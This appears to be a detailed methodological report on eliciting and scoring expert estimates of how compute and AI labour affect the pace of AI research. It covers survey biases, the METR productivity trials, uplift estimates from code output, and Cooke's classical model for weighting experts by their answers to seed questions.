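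Millner, Calel and colleagues (2012), in *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?*, questioned whether a probability distribution adequately describes what scientists believe about climate sensitivity. That concern is stronger for experiment compute. Climate scientists had physical models, a temperature record and evidence from past climates, and they still disagreed by more than a factor of two about warming by 2050. Morgan also cautions that people can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict it, particularly where individual and social behaviour determine the outcome. Such behaviour partly determines the pace of a research laboratory.

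### Conditional questions

When an exponent may change as AI improves, it is useful to ask a conditional question, which asks for an estimate on the assumption that some other event has happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed an exponent of 0.25 for giving one team a whole company's compute today, but 1 if AI systems wrote the code almost at once. A researcher asked for a single exponent "over the next five years" would have to combine those cases with her own forecast of when coding becomes automatic. An interviewer can separate the estimates from the forecast by asking how fast she would work with half the compute under present conditions, then asking the same question on the assumption that AI systems write and debug every experiment within minutes, and finally asking how likely it is that AI systems will be able to do that.

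METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried conditional questions in a small pilot in 2025. The participants were 8 people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, people with excellent records in general forecasting competitions. The participants estimated the chance that, before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be three times the earlier pace. They then estimated this chance again, assuming that AI systems had passed various tests.

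The pilot measured effective compute against the algorithms available at the time of the earlier of two models, and allowed a developer about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra compute. Despite these careful definitions, some participants' explanations suggested that they had interpreted the concepts differently.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
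| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The assumption reduced the gap between the groups from 12 percentage points to 2.5, and METR concluded that observing such a result would resolve most of the groups' disagreement. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters. The experts' median hardly changed, which could mean that they already expected AI systems to succeed at such projects or that they didn't think success would matter much. Asking for the probability of the condition as well would distinguish between these explanations. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI systems beat humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day, since many participants already expected that by 2027. Assuming a separate panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts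 in the study thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

Participants in the pilot also estimated how likely such an acceleration was to lead to extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year. Without assuming an acceleration, the experts' median probabilities were above 18 percent for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5 percent. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided about that, so the two groups were partly imagining different scenarios. METR warns that the sample wasn't representative of AI experts and that some medians are fragile, because individual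 answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude.

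## Which errors recur in these estimates?

A careful interview can't remove every error. Experiments have found that people misjudge compounding, shift their estimates towards numbers they have just seen and give ranges that are too narrow. Most of the participants were students or members of ordinary households, and nobody has measured how strongly these errors affect AI researchers' answers about compute. Forecasters suspect other errors mainly because estimates that should agree don't. The closest thing to a direct test is METR's randomised trial of whether software developers can tell how much AI speeds up their work.

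### Compounding and straight lines

Wagenaar and Sagaria (1975), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, showed people the start of an exponentially growing series and asked them to continue it. Often, two thirds of the participants gave less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found a related error in American survey data, where nearly all respondents underestimated the interest rate implied by a loan's repayments. In their model, a sum at interest rate i grows by a factor of $(1+i)^t$ over t periods, but a biased person in effect calculates $(1+i)^{(1-\theta)t}$, where θ measures the bias. The same bias in judging a power law would multiply the exponent by 1 − θ, so a θ of 0.25 would turn an exponent of 0.4 into 0.3.

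People also tend to expect straight-line relationships. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, trained people to predict one quantity from another, then used each person's answers to train the next person. Most of these chains of learners drifted to a rising straight line, even when the first person had learned from a U-shaped curve or random points. This preference probably matters more when the evidence is weak, as it is for a budget nobody has had.

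The two errors can push an estimated exponent in opposite directions. Suppose the true exponent is 0.4. One researcher correctly judges the effect of the first doubling or halving, then adds or subtracts the same amount for each further one. Another extends a straight line from today's budget, assuming that every extra chip adds as much as the last.

| Change in compute | True speed | Same amount per doubling (implied exponent) | Straight line (implied exponent) |
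|---|---|---|---|
| ÷ 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 (0.71) | 0.64 (0.19) |
| × 10 | 2.5 | 2.1 (0.31) | 4.6 (0.66) |
| × 1,000 | 16 | 4.2 (0.21) | 400 (0.87) |

Experts who add the same amount per doubling underestimate gains and overestimate losses. This matches the pattern in the Slack poll but explains only part of the gap. A researcher who reasoned this way and expected to keep 0.6 of her speed after a tenfold cut would expect about 1.45 times her speed from a tenfold increase, but the poll's median was 1.18. Straight-line thinking would produce the opposite pattern. An interviewer can guard against both errors by doing the multiplication and showing the expert the result.

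### Anchors and narrow ranges

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people what percentage of United Nations members were African countries, after a wheel of fortune had stopped at either 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25 percent for people who saw 10 and 45 percent for those who saw 65. They also gave students five seconds to estimate a product. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320, so both groups stayed much too close to the results of their first few multiplications.

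Anchoring pulls estimates of an exponent towards whatever number the question mentions. Asking whether ten times the compute would make someone "twice as fast" suggests an exponent of 0.30. The Twitter poll behind AI 2027 offered "more than twice as fast" as its top band, which may have made a doubling seem like a lot, but nobody tested this. A pollster could measure the effect by showing different bands to two random halves of the sample.

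The people who interpret a survey can also anchor on its answers. A sensible precaution is to record an estimate before seeing the answers, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did. They asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how many times faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best people rather than its median person. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated 4, and the median answer was 6.25.

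The classic evidence that people give ranges that are too narrow comes from Alpert and Raiffa's *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982). Their students gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2 percent of the time but missed it about 43 percent of the time. Feedback roughly halved the misses. If errors follow a normal distribution, ranges that miss 43 percent of the time would have to be about three times as wide to miss only 2 percent. An expert's range of 0.3 to 0.5 for an exponent would then become 0.1 to 0.7, and her forecast of the gain from a thousandfold increase in compute would widen from 8 to 32 times to 2 to 126 times. The threefold figure is only a rough indication of how large the error could be, because the students answered general-knowledge questions and an expert may do better on her own subject.

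### Percentages or odds

The answer format can affect estimates even when the question stays the same. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability of human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 5 percent. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it gave examples of very unlikely events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for the answer as "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. Because the follow-up changed both the format and the examples, it doesn't show which mattered more.

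An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, thought the format had probably affected experts and superforecasters less than the public, because most of the experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but the follow-up tested only the public.

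Format should matter much less for questions about research speed than for tiny probabilities, because the factors involved are fairly close to one. Still, some people may respond differently to "30 percent slower", "0.7 times as fast" and "ten weeks of work now takes fourteen", although these mean almost the same thing. Nobody has tested which format gives higher exponents. Survey designers can assign formats at random, convert the answers to exponents and report any difference.

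### Faster researchers or faster research

Someone who says that AI makes her 20 percent more productive may mean that she works 20 percent faster or that her company's algorithms improve 20 percent faster. Research also needs compute, so working 20 percent faster usually speeds up progress by less than 20 percent. A forecaster who confuses the two will overestimate the effect of labour and underestimate the compute exponent.

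In 2025, Lifland and one of his readers disagreed about how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. The AI 2027 website gave figures of 1.05 times for December 2024 and 1.13 times for April 2025, but the reader thought the true figure was nearer 2. Lifland cited a small survey of researchers at leading companies, most of whom had said about 1.1 to 1.2. The reader then asked why the website's 1.05 was lower than the survey's figure.

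Lifland replied that researchers probably underestimate how much of a gain in labour doesn't turn into overall progress. Other answers in the survey suggested that at least two respondents hadn't understood the difference between labour and overall progress. The survey question was also about a world without AI released after 2022, while the website seemed to use 2023 as its baseline, which should make its figure slightly lower. The forecasters had also thought about the question for longer than the respondents. He wasn't sure how they had arrived at 1.05, but guessed that they had estimated it mostly independently and used the survey as a check.

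The reader objected that reducing a 20 percent speed-up to 5 percent after seeing the answers might hide a real signal. He asked whether some question would need no correction, or whether the forecasters could choose the correction in advance. Lifland said he would adjust the answers less if respondents explained how they had inferred faster progress from faster labour.

Lifland was probably right to reduce 1.2, but reducing it as far as 1.05 is hard to justify. The step from labour to progress explains the whole reduction only if the labour exponent is 0.27 (1.2^0.27 ≈ 1.05), which makes the compute exponent 0.73 if the two add up to one. AI 2027 estimates a sevenfold gain from researchers who are 30 times as fast. That implies a labour exponent of 0.57, which would reduce 1.2 only to 1.11. The different baseline and the forecasters' own judgement have to account for the rest. The question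 also asked about algorithmic progress, so some respondents may already have converted from labour to progress, and correcting their answers would count the same loss twice.

Lifland made one prediction in advance, that people outside the leading companies would report larger speed-ups because their work depends less on compute. A forecaster can also set a correction in advance by publishing its formula before the survey opens, then report results with and without the correction.

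Speed can be mistaken for value even when people report on their own work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of the work were between 1.4 and 2. For example, using AI to build a chart that would otherwise have taken days, but that the project hardly needs, raises a worker's speed far more than the value of her work. Wording also mattered, since two of the value questions should have given roughly equivalent answers but their results differed noticeably.

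### From lines of code to research value

Using company records avoids some problems with self-reports but brings in other assumptions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per person per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note of July 2026, *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa of METR estimated what this meant for the value of a researcher's work. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, and AI helped only with coding, a Cobb-Douglas function gives

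$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where M is the increase in code and U is the researcher uplift, meaning how many times as fast researchers would have to work without AI to produce the same value. With β at one half, eight times the code gives an uplift of 2.83.

Kwa then used a CES function to check how much the result depends on whether code can replace other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend less time on coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code then requires a much larger speed-up per hour of coding, about 23-fold in one of his cases, and researchers have more time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a speed-up of about fivefold is enough. The uplift is 2.75 in the first case and 2.91 in the second. The two are close because 8 is near $e^2$, or 7.39, where a small change in substitutability makes no difference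 to the uplift.

However, the estimate is sensitive to β, an elicited exponent. The uplift is 1.9 if coding took 30 percent of researchers' time and 4.3 if it took 70 percent. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer of people he had asked, and he was quite uncertain about it.

More code may also be worth less per line. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's range falls to 2.3–2.7. It falls further, to 1.8–2.1, if AI also writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is a weak estimate from METR's 2025 developer trial. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thought a twofold uplift was plausible but that Kwa had relied too heavily on one measure. He suggested that useful code might have grown only about 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of 1.6 by the simple formula.

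To estimate overall progress, Kwa used Greenblatt's estimate of 0.55 for the exponent on labour. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and Rush's 1.6 makes it 1.3 times as fast. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's April 2026 statement that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 seems possible, but it assumes that useful code grew nearly as fast as total code. Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by measuring how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they use.

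### Multiplying a list of factors

Breaking an estimate into parts helps people remember causes they might otherwise miss, but multiplying the parts can produce extreme totals. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated in three ways how much an AI system would speed up software progress if it matched the best human researchers, worked 30 times as fast and ran as 30 times as many agents. In the first, they listed separate gains on top of a fivefold speed-up from automated coding:

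| Factor | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Moving compute quickly to the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Better experiment design, debugging and early stopping | 1.5 to 3 |
| Smaller experiments | 1.5 to 3 |
| Experiments that test more at once | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Better choice of research through more thinking | 2 to 8 |
| Better choice of research through better thinkers | 1.5 to 5 |
| Blind spots shared by near-identical copies | 0.3 to 1 |
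| Coding already automated | 5 |

The product was 417, with a 90 percent interval from 130 to 1,900. At that pace, a year's progress would take about 21 hours. The second method, based on the Slack poll, multiplied 7 for faster researchers by 3 for more researchers, 2.5 for better researchers and roughly 0.5 for lost diversity, giving 26. The third method multiplied the tenfold software speed-up derived from Forethought's interviews by the same 2.5, giving 24. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought 417 felt too high and chose 25, partly because the two survey-based methods had given similar results.

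They were right to reject 417, because several of its factors overlap. For example, a company that stops bad experiments early has less waste left to remove by making experiments smaller. Their separate estimate for automated coding had also included moving compute between projects, with the same range of 1.5 to 3. Counting this gain twice at the upper value of 3 multiplies research speed by 9, well above the roughly fivefold gain in their example of a team that gets all of its company's compute.

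The total also conflicts with their other guesses. Even if research needed no compute, the factors in the second method would give only 30 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.5, or about 112. To reach 417 with those factors, the compute exponent would have to be about −0.4, which would mean that researchers work faster with fewer chips. The 90 percent interval also excludes 24 and 26. Kokotajlo and Lifland had warned that the interval in a similar calculation for automated coding covered only uncertainty within the model, but readers can easily forget such a warning.

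The agreement between 26 and 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. Both methods use the factor of 2.5 from the poll of eight friends, so an error in it would move both results together. Only the second method includes the loss of diversity. Forethought's scenario keeps that diversity by copying every employee, while AI 2027 copies a system modelled on the best employees. Applying the same loss to the third method would halve its result to about 12.

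Kokotajlo and Lifland report that in Forethought's interviews, the speed-ups from separate causes multiplied to an average of 14, while direct estimates of the overall speed-up averaged about 5. The individual answers show that one researcher accounts for most of the difference. The table uses the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale and counts only the four possible gains the interviewer asked about.

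| Researcher | Product of separate factors | Direct answers about overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2 | at least 5 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2,800 | 20 |
| 4 | at least 10 | 2.5 to 10 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 3 to 10 |

These products average about 13, close to the published 14. Without researcher 3, they average 3.5, and the direct answers average 3.7. Researchers 2 and 4 described some gains only in words, so their true products are probably higher. Researcher 2 also named four technical improvements worth a factor of 2 each, and including them raises the 3.5 average to about 7. Itemising therefore seems to inflate some people's estimates a lot and others' hardly at all.

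The factors also differed from the direct answers because most of them described only how much faster the experimental part of a project would go. If experiments take half of a project's time and become 8 times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.8 times as fast. But Researcher 5's product is lower than the direct answer, possibly because it leaves out gains from faster work outside experiments.

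The direct answers are more trustworthy as totals, although people who estimate products by intuition can also guess too low, as Tversky and Kahneman's students did. An interviewer can ask for the total first, then for each factor assuming the earlier ones already apply, and then have the expert reconcile the answers. Overestimating the speed-up from labour makes compute seem less limiting, so this error usually lowers the estimated compute exponent.

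### What developers believed and what METR measured

Most estimates of research speed assume that people can judge how fast they would work under different conditions. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested such a judgement in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI use randomly allowed or forbidden for each task.

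| Estimate | Change in time with AI | Implied speed |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% | × 1.64 |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% | × 1.61 |
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% | × 1.32 |
| Developers, after the study | −20% | × 1.25 |
| Measured | +19% | × 0.84 |

After they had finished, the developers still believed that AI had helped, and they overestimated their speed with it by a factor of about 1.5. Yet they were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. People who know their own work well can therefore still misjudge how a change in tools would affect it, and the same may be true of a change in compute.

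The slowdown itself may not occur elsewhere. The projects were large and mature, the developers had worked on them for an average of five years, and fewer than half had used the main AI coding tool before. Becker and colleagues thought that AI might already help a lot in smaller or less familiar projects. The tools have also improved greatly since early 2025.

METR (2026) tried to update the August 2025 result with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for the original group (confidence interval 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and 4 percent less for the new group (15 percent less to 9 percent more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks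 for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers running several AI agents at once found it hard to record their time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a 20 percent speed-up, using assumptions chosen to favour a high figure. That is well below what many developers report, but the reanalysis can't measure the speed-up on tasks that nobody submitted.

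METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) tried a cheaper method, using a language model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the tasks in 5,305 coding sessions by 7 METR staff. Estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. Epoch AI, which made a similar estimate for one software repository, calls such figures an upper bound, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

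Inflated self-reports can make compute look more important than it is, as well as less. Suppose research goes 1.2 times as fast and staff say they work twice as fast. The implied labour exponent is 0.26. If staff overestimate their speed by the same factor of 1.5 as the developers in the trial, the true speed-up is 1.34 and the labour exponent is 0.62. If the labour and compute exponents add up to one, the compute exponent falls from 0.74 to 0.38. A forecaster should test how much the result changes if self-reported speed-ups are too high.

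### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

AI enthusiasts may be more likely to answer a questionnaire about AI, which would bias survey results upwards, but less likely to join an experiment that sometimes takes their AI tools away, which would bias experimental results downwards. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed for the 2026 survey responded. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth, but it also considers that they may have overcorrected or do different kinds of work.

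METR also reviewed seven respondents who had claimed at least tenfold gains in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. A survey can discourage such claims by asking respondents to name work that others can inspect.

Respondents to the Slack poll seem to have been people whose work needs little compute, and weighting their answers by enthusiasm for AI wouldn't correct for that. A survey should therefore record how much compute each respondent uses and report results separately for heavy and light users.

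Nobody has measured how commercial interest affects these estimates, and it could push them either way. In Lifland's exchange, the reader cited the head of an 80-person engineering company who said engineering was no longer a bottleneck. Another participant replied that many software executives would say so, especially to someone who might later speak to their board or investors. A company raising money for chips would also benefit if people believed that research speed depends heavily on compute. But some incentives favour lower estimates. Anthropic's safety assessment considers whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress, so a figure above 2 could bring extra scrutiny.

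Respondents can disclose their employer and shareholdings, and forecasters can check whether people with opposing interests give similar exponents. METR recommends surveying managers and productivity researchers, who may have a better basis for judging gains across a company. But a manager who approved the spending on AI tools also has a reason to believe it was worthwhile.

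## How can experts be tested before the answer is known?

An interviewer can test how good a researcher's estimates are by including seed questions, whose answers the interviewer knows or will soon know but the researcher doesn't. If her ranges contain the true values about as often as she says they should, the interviewer has some reason to trust her range for an exponent that nobody has measured.

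The best-known procedure of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the late 1980s. Analysts have used it to estimate risks from nuclear plants, volcanoes and melting ice sheets. They score each expert on the seed questions, then give those who scored higher more weight on the target questions, the ones the study is about.

### Calibration, information and weights

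As Hanea and Nane (2021) explain in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, experts usually state three values for each question: one that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, one with a 50 percent chance and one with a 95 percent chance. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities $p$ of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. After $M$ seed questions, the analyst finds the share $s_k$ of true values that fell in each interval and calculates

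$$T = 2M \sum_{k=1}^{4} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. T is zero if the shares match the stated probabilities exactly, and it grows as they move apart. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

$$\text{Cal} = P(\chi^2_3 \ge T)$$

Here $\chi^2_3$ is a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. A high score is good.

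Someone who knows very little can still be well calibrated by giving very wide ranges, so the method also measures how much each answer narrows things down. For one question, the information score is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the share of all plausible answers that lies in interval $k$. The plausible answers normally run from the lowest to the highest value that any expert gave, stretched if necessary to include the truth, plus 10 percent at each end. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over them scores zero. The analyst averages $I$ over the questions and sets each expert's weight in proportion to

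$$w = \text{Cal} \times I \ \text{ if } \text{Cal} \ge \alpha, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

The analyst chooses the cut-off α by scoring the combined panel as if it were one more expert and keeping the value that gives the best score. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands within a panel, while information scores usually vary by a factor of a few.

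The last step is to average the experts' distributions, which is different from averaging their percentiles. Suppose one expert's 90 percent range for an exponent is 0.05 to 0.15 and another's is 0.65 to 0.75. Averaging the ends of these ranges gives 0.35 to 0.45, which both experts consider very unlikely, whereas averaging the distributions keeps a peak in each expert's range.

### An invented example with ten questions

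Suppose three researchers predict the test scores of ten models. To keep the arithmetic simple, each researcher gives the same three values for every model, and plausible scores range from 0 to 100 percent.

| Researcher | 5%, 50% and 95% values | True values in the four intervals | T | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 50, 55 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 | 1.76 | 0.003 | 0 |
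| B | 30, 50, 70 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 24% |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 76% |

Researcher A's ranges should have missed one true value in ten, but they missed six. She gets no weight with a cut-off of 0.05, and would get less than 1 percent of the weight without one. Her narrow ranges give her the highest information score, but that can't make up for her poor calibration.

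Ten questions are enough to expose someone as overconfident as A, but they are much less reliable for detecting smaller faults. If four true values fell outside an expert's ranges, two on each side, and the other six were split evenly above and below her medians, she would score 0.10 and stay on a panel with a cut-off of 0.05. An expert whose 90 percent ranges hold the truth only 70 percent of the time would pass that cut-off in about 7 out of 10 such tests. With twenty questions and the same proportion of misses, the first expert's score would fall to 0.006.

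Ten questions don't separate B from C either, as their results differ by one true value at each end. C's 0.83 is the best possible score on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half a true value in an interval. Hanea and Nane give an example in which two experts state identical ranges and differ only in four medians, which one of them gets exactly right. That expert scores 0.39 and the other scores 0.83. Hanea and Nane recommend treating scores above about 0.05 as good without ranking them closely, but the weights are proportional to the scores and so still rank them. They also recommend at least 15 seed questions in a workshop of a day or more, instead of the 8 to 10 that Cooke originally suggested.

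Most experts do badly on this test. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, 73 percent scored below 0.05. Combined panels, including those that weighted every expert equally, did much better, and only about 7 percent of them scored below 0.05.

### Do the weights help on other questions?

The weights are useful only if experts who do well on seed questions also do well on target questions. Researchers rarely learn the answers to the target questions, so they test the weights on seed questions they held back. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, calculated weights from 80 percent of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights on the product of calibration and information in 26 of 33 studies. If the two methods were equally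 good, the probability of a result at least this strong would be 0.001.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the count of studies in which performance-weighted panels did better than equally weighted ones to 42 of 49. Their advantage came from narrower distributions. On the held-back questions, performance-weighted panels had an average calibration score of 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equally weighted panels and an expected 0.5 for a perfectly calibrated source.

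Before these tests, Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, had tested the method on questions that didn't set the weights. He removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the others. By Colson and Cooke's account, performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng later ran two analyses of this kind, and found a significant advantage across 28 studies in one but none across 40 in the other.

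Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin has an 80 percent chance of landing heads and another says 20 percent. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the panel gives heads a probability of 50 percent. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the panel gives tails a probability of only 32 percent when predicting the removed toss. The example is extreme, but the argument is sound. Some of the same bias should affect any test that splits a fixed set of questions, so performance weights probably won those 26 studies despite it.

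*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises a more serious objection. Comparisons of Cooke's performance weighting with equal weighting have used the same product of scores that sets the weights, which may favour Cooke's method. Distance from the true value is a more independent measure. When Cooke and colleagues compared ways of getting a single best estimate, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as taking the median of the performance-weighted distribution, and 1.46 times as large as taking the median of the equally weighted one. This implies that errors under equal weights were only about 1.13 times those under performance weights. Most of the improvement came from asking experts for full ranges and combining them into one distribution, which needs no seed questions.

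Cooke and colleagues also tested whether differences between experts are noise. They shuffled the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study, to create imaginary experts with no lasting skill. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration should exceed 95 percent of the shuffled averages in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better across seed questions, but weaker evidence that they are better on target questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage might not carry over if it comes from something particular to the seeds. Most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators, although they have published their data.

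Clemen also asked whether the method rewards experts for reporting what they believe about each quantity. It doesn't always when there are few questions. If researcher B were sure that all ten true values lay inside her ranges, she could raise her score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately giving one range that was far too high and one that was far too low. With a cut-off above zero, honest reporting becomes the best strategy as the number of questions grows very large, but ten questions are too few to guarantee this.

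### Scoring a whole distribution

A proper scoring rule removes that incentive, because an expert gets her best expected score on each question by stating her true beliefs. The logarithmic score is $\ln f(y)$, where $f$ is the density of her distribution and $y$ is the true value. It is high if she put a lot of probability near the truth. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{x \ge y\}\big)^2\,dx$$

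where $F(x)$ is the probability she gave to values up to $x$, and the second term jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. The CRPS measures the gap between her distribution and the one she would have given if she had known the answer, so lower is better. For an expert who states a single number, it equals the distance from the truth.

The two rules treat overconfidence very differently. Suppose two experts give normal distributions for an exponent, both with a mean of 0.42, but one with a standard deviation of 0.18 and the other with 0.05.

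| True exponent | Log score, wide | Log score, narrow | CRPS, wide | CRPS, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.79 | 2.00 | 0.043 | 0.015 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | −3.70 | 0.102 | 0.142 |

Averaged over the two cases, the wide distribution has a much better logarithmic score, 0.57 to −0.85, while the CRPS is nearly the same for both distributions, at 0.072 and 0.078. Narrow ranges that miss should matter a lot to a forecaster who will apply an exponent to a thousandfold increase in compute, so the logarithmic score is the better choice for that use.

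The logarithmic score also has the advantage that the difference between two experts' scores is the same whether the analyst scores the exponent or the multiplier it implies. With the CRPS, the choice of scale can change which expert scores better. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) combined questions measured in different units by using a version of the CRPS that replaces each true value with the share of the expert's distribution below it. They compared this version with Cooke's measure and three others on 49 studies and concluded that it overlooks important biases. It was also the only one of the five measures that didn't favour performance weights over equal weights on calibration.

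Both rules need a complete distribution, but experts normally state only three or five values, so the analyst has to fill in the rest. Rongen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this by hiding some of the values experts had given, and neither predicted the hidden values well. The logarithmic score is especially sensitive to how the analyst fills in the distribution, because it can depend heavily on a thin tail that the expert never described. Cooke's calibration score uses only the interval that contains the true value. With three stated values per question, it makes sense to use Cooke's score for calibration and to check whether the logarithmic score ranks the experts the same way.

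### Seed questions about scaling

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions from the same field as the target questions, whose answers become known soon after the interview. Past results from the same field, or future results from a neighbouring one, are reasonable substitutes. They also advise asking seed and target questions in the same format, because skill at one kind of judgement may not transfer to another. If the target questions are about test scores or research speed, the seed questions should be too.

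For capability, an interviewer could show an expert the scores of the small models in a family and ask about a larger one. Suppose three models trained with 10^21, 3 × 10^21 and 10^22 operations score 31, 38 and 45 percent on a test, and the interviewer asks how the model trained with 10^23 operations scored. Extending a straight line against the logarithm of compute gives 59 percent. An expert who gives low, middle and high estimates of 50, 59 and 66 percent has also implied that the slope is probably between 5 and 21 points per tenfold increase in compute.

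The other two responses offer fewer usable seeds, and each has an obvious weakness:

| Possible seed question | Response it tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a model ten times larger than those shown | Capability to training compute | Experts may remember the result |
| Result of a training run still under way | Capability to training compute | A developer has to share it |
| Delay to a past project that lost half its chips | Research speed to experiment compute | Staff or goals may have changed too |
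| Time a finished project's experiments would have taken on half the chips, worked out from its log | Research speed to experiment compute | The team had no chance to adapt |
| Efficiency gained by another kind of software as research effort doubled | Software progress to cumulative research effort | The field may behave differently |

The question about the project that lost half its chips is the closest to what forecasters ask about experiment compute. A company could find such cases in its own records, and it should test researchers who neither worked on the project nor heard how it went. But each case involves only one team, so an expert might judge these cases well and still misjudge the effect of changing the whole company's budget.

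**Leakage** is a serious problem because an expert who remembers a published curve looks like an excellent forecaster. Suppose a fourth researcher in the invented example remembers all ten scores and gives ranges that extend one point either side of her medians. Five true values fall just below her medians and five just above. Her calibration score is only 0.55, the same as B's, but her information score is about 3.2, so she would get 58 percent of the weight. The safest seeds are unpublished results. If the interviewer has to use published ones, he can choose obscure model families, remove their names, and ask after each answer whether the expert recognised the data. Questions about prediction loss are especially poor seeds, since anyone who knows the published scaling laws can calculate a good answer.

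Seed questions about one model family also provide less information than their number suggests. If a flaw in the training data made all of a family's larger models do unexpectedly badly, every expert would miss in the same direction on every question about them. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that such shared causes make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In his simulations, a test meant to reject 5 percent of calibrated experts rejected up to 68 percent. In three social-science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

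Adding more questions from the same source doesn't solve this. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 after allowing for what the expert knows, any number of them is worth at most about 15 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit is about 7. A panel on scaling should therefore take one or two questions from each of many families, tests and laboratories.

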